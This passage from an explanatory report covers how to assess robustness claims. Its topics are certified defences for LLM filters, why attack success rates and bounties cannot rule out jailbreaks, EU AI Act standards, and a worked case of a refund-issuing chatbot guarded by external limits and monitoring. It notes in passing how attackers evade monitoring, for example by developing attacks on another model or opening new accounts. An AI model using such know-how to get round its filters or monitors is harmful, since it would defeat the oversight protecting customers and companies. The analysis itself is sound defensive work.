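If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original request, so the procedure catches the altered request whenever the filter flags the original. The proof doesn't depend on the size of either model. But it covers only added tokens, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who rephrases the request. Allowing additions anywhere makes the procedure much slower, since there are about 75 million ways to remove five tokens from a 100-token prompt. Checking more versions also raises the risk of rejecting harmless requests.

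A radius makes sense again for the images that vision-language models take alongside text. If the question has a fixed set of answers, such as whether a photograph shows a stop sign, randomized smoothing can certify the majority answer over noisy copies of the photograph. At one second per copy, 100,000 copies would take about 28 hours on a single machine. An open-ended description has no single decision to certify unless someone first defines which descriptions count as equivalent.

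### What developers of frontier models report

Developers describe the testing of new models in documents called system cards. In 2026, the evidence in these cards about how well a model resists attack consists mostly of attack success rates, findings from expert testers and results from bounties, which are rewards for anyone who breaks the model's safeguards. All three come from searching for successful attacks, so they can reveal failures but can't rule them out.

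A success rate means little unless the developer also states how many attempts each attacker had. Two models can both have a 1% success rate per attempt but differ in how they hold up to repeated attacks. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once 63% of the time. If the attack always works on the same 1% of tasks and never on the rest, 100 attempts are no better than one. A useful report gives the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, for several numbers of attempts.

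*AutoDojo* shows that adaptive attacks matter as much here as for images. Expert testers can also adapt to a defence, so their failure to break it is better evidence of robustness than a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks. How much better depends on the testers' time, skill and access. An unclaimed bounty shows only that no participant found and reported a qualifying failure before the deadline. A small reward might attract few capable people, and someone who found a serious weakness might have reasons not to report it.

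European law gives little guidance on how to weigh such results. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, which include large language models, by October 2026. The Commission points developers to a code of practice, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity. Article 15 applies when a language model is part of a high-risk system. CEN and CENELEC have included a short clause on generative models in their cybersecurity draft.

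### Two systems before an assessor

Suppose an assessor has to review two systems. One is a small network that reads traffic signs in a car, and the other is a frontier language model that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. Both developers report strong results across many attacks. The figures that follow are invented.

The developer of the sign reader tested it on 10,000 images at a radius of 2/255. The sign reader classified 9,700 correctly, and a pool of attacks broke 300 of those. The network is small enough for a verifier, which proved it robust on 8,900 of the remaining 9,400 images and left 500 undecided. The developer of the language model tried many attacks on each of 1,000 requests that the model should refuse, and got a harmful answer to 20.

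| Conclusion | Sign reader | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| It resists these attacks better than the previous version | Yes, if both versions faced equally thorough attacks | Yes, if the attackers had the same budget and access, and the same judge scored both |
| Share of test cases that withstand every allowed change | Between 89% and 94% | At most 98%, with no useful lower limit |
| A particular case withstands every allowed change | Yes, for the 8,900 proved images | No |
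| Errors are rare when nobody is attacking | Yes, given enough random images from the roads where the car will drive | Yes, given enough random requests from real customers and a reliable judge |

The language model has the higher figure under attack, but the assessor knows less about it. Its 98% could fall far if someone finds a better attack. The sign reader's figure can't fall below 89% on these images, provided the proofs are correct for the arithmetic of the car's computer. A robustness score from the developer that agrees with the results of every attack wouldn't change either limit, but it could help the assessor decide which of the 500 undecided images to examine first.

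#### The sign reader

Even a certified accuracy of 100% would not make the car safe. A certificate for changes of up to 2/255 does not cover a sticker on a sign, low sun or heavy rain, and it does not show that the original reading was right. The assessor would need to test these conditions separately, and the wider system would have to cope with the remaining errors.

The car could compare each reading with a map, or with readings from earlier video frames. Suppose the network misreads 1 sign in 1,000 and the map is wrong for 1 in 100. If the errors are independent, both are wrong for 1 sign in 100,000. But if temporary speed limits are hard to read and missing from the map, the errors coincide, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The developer therefore has to measure how often the two fail together. Errors across video frames are even less independent, because a sticker on the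 sign appears in all of them.

A certificate could also help while the car is driving. A complete verifier is too slow for this, but a Lipschitz-by-design network gives a certified radius with every reading. The car could slow down or alert the driver when the radius is too small. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates can help rank inputs by risk, though only as a heuristic.

The EU AI Act leaves much of this argument to vehicle regulation. Article 109 requires future rules on vehicle safety to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, just as for aviation. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists an international specification on functional safety and AI as still under development in July 2026. Until such documents are final, assessors have to decide how much they can rely on a fallback.

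#### The language model

For the language model, the assessor can conclude that known attacks mostly fail and that breaking the safeguards probably takes more effort than before. Neither conclusion supports a claim about new attacks, so the rest of the safety argument has to show that there are limits on what a successful attacker could do.

Refunds are the easier part. The company can put a separate program between the model and the payment system to reject any refund above €100 and any second refund on the same order. This program is ordinary software with a few simple rules, so developers can test it thoroughly or even prove it correct. A customer who takes full control of the model could still get improper refunds of up to €100 per order, but a daily limit across all customers would cap the total loss. The company could also require an employee to approve unusual cases, although employees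 who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

No such limit works when the answer itself is harmful, for instance if the model gives a customer dangerous instructions. The company then depends on filters and monitoring, which attackers can also try to evade. Monitoring is still useful because many attacks take repeated attempts. If an attacker needs 100 attempts on average and the company suspends accounts after five suspicious ones, most attackers will lose their accounts before they succeed. Monitoring is much less effective against someone who develops the attack on another model or can easily open new accounts.

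The assessor could reasonably approve the refund service with these limits but reject the same model for a task in which one harmful answer would be catastrophic. The attack results are the same in both cases, but only the refund service has a limit on the damage that holds even if every safeguard inside the model fails.
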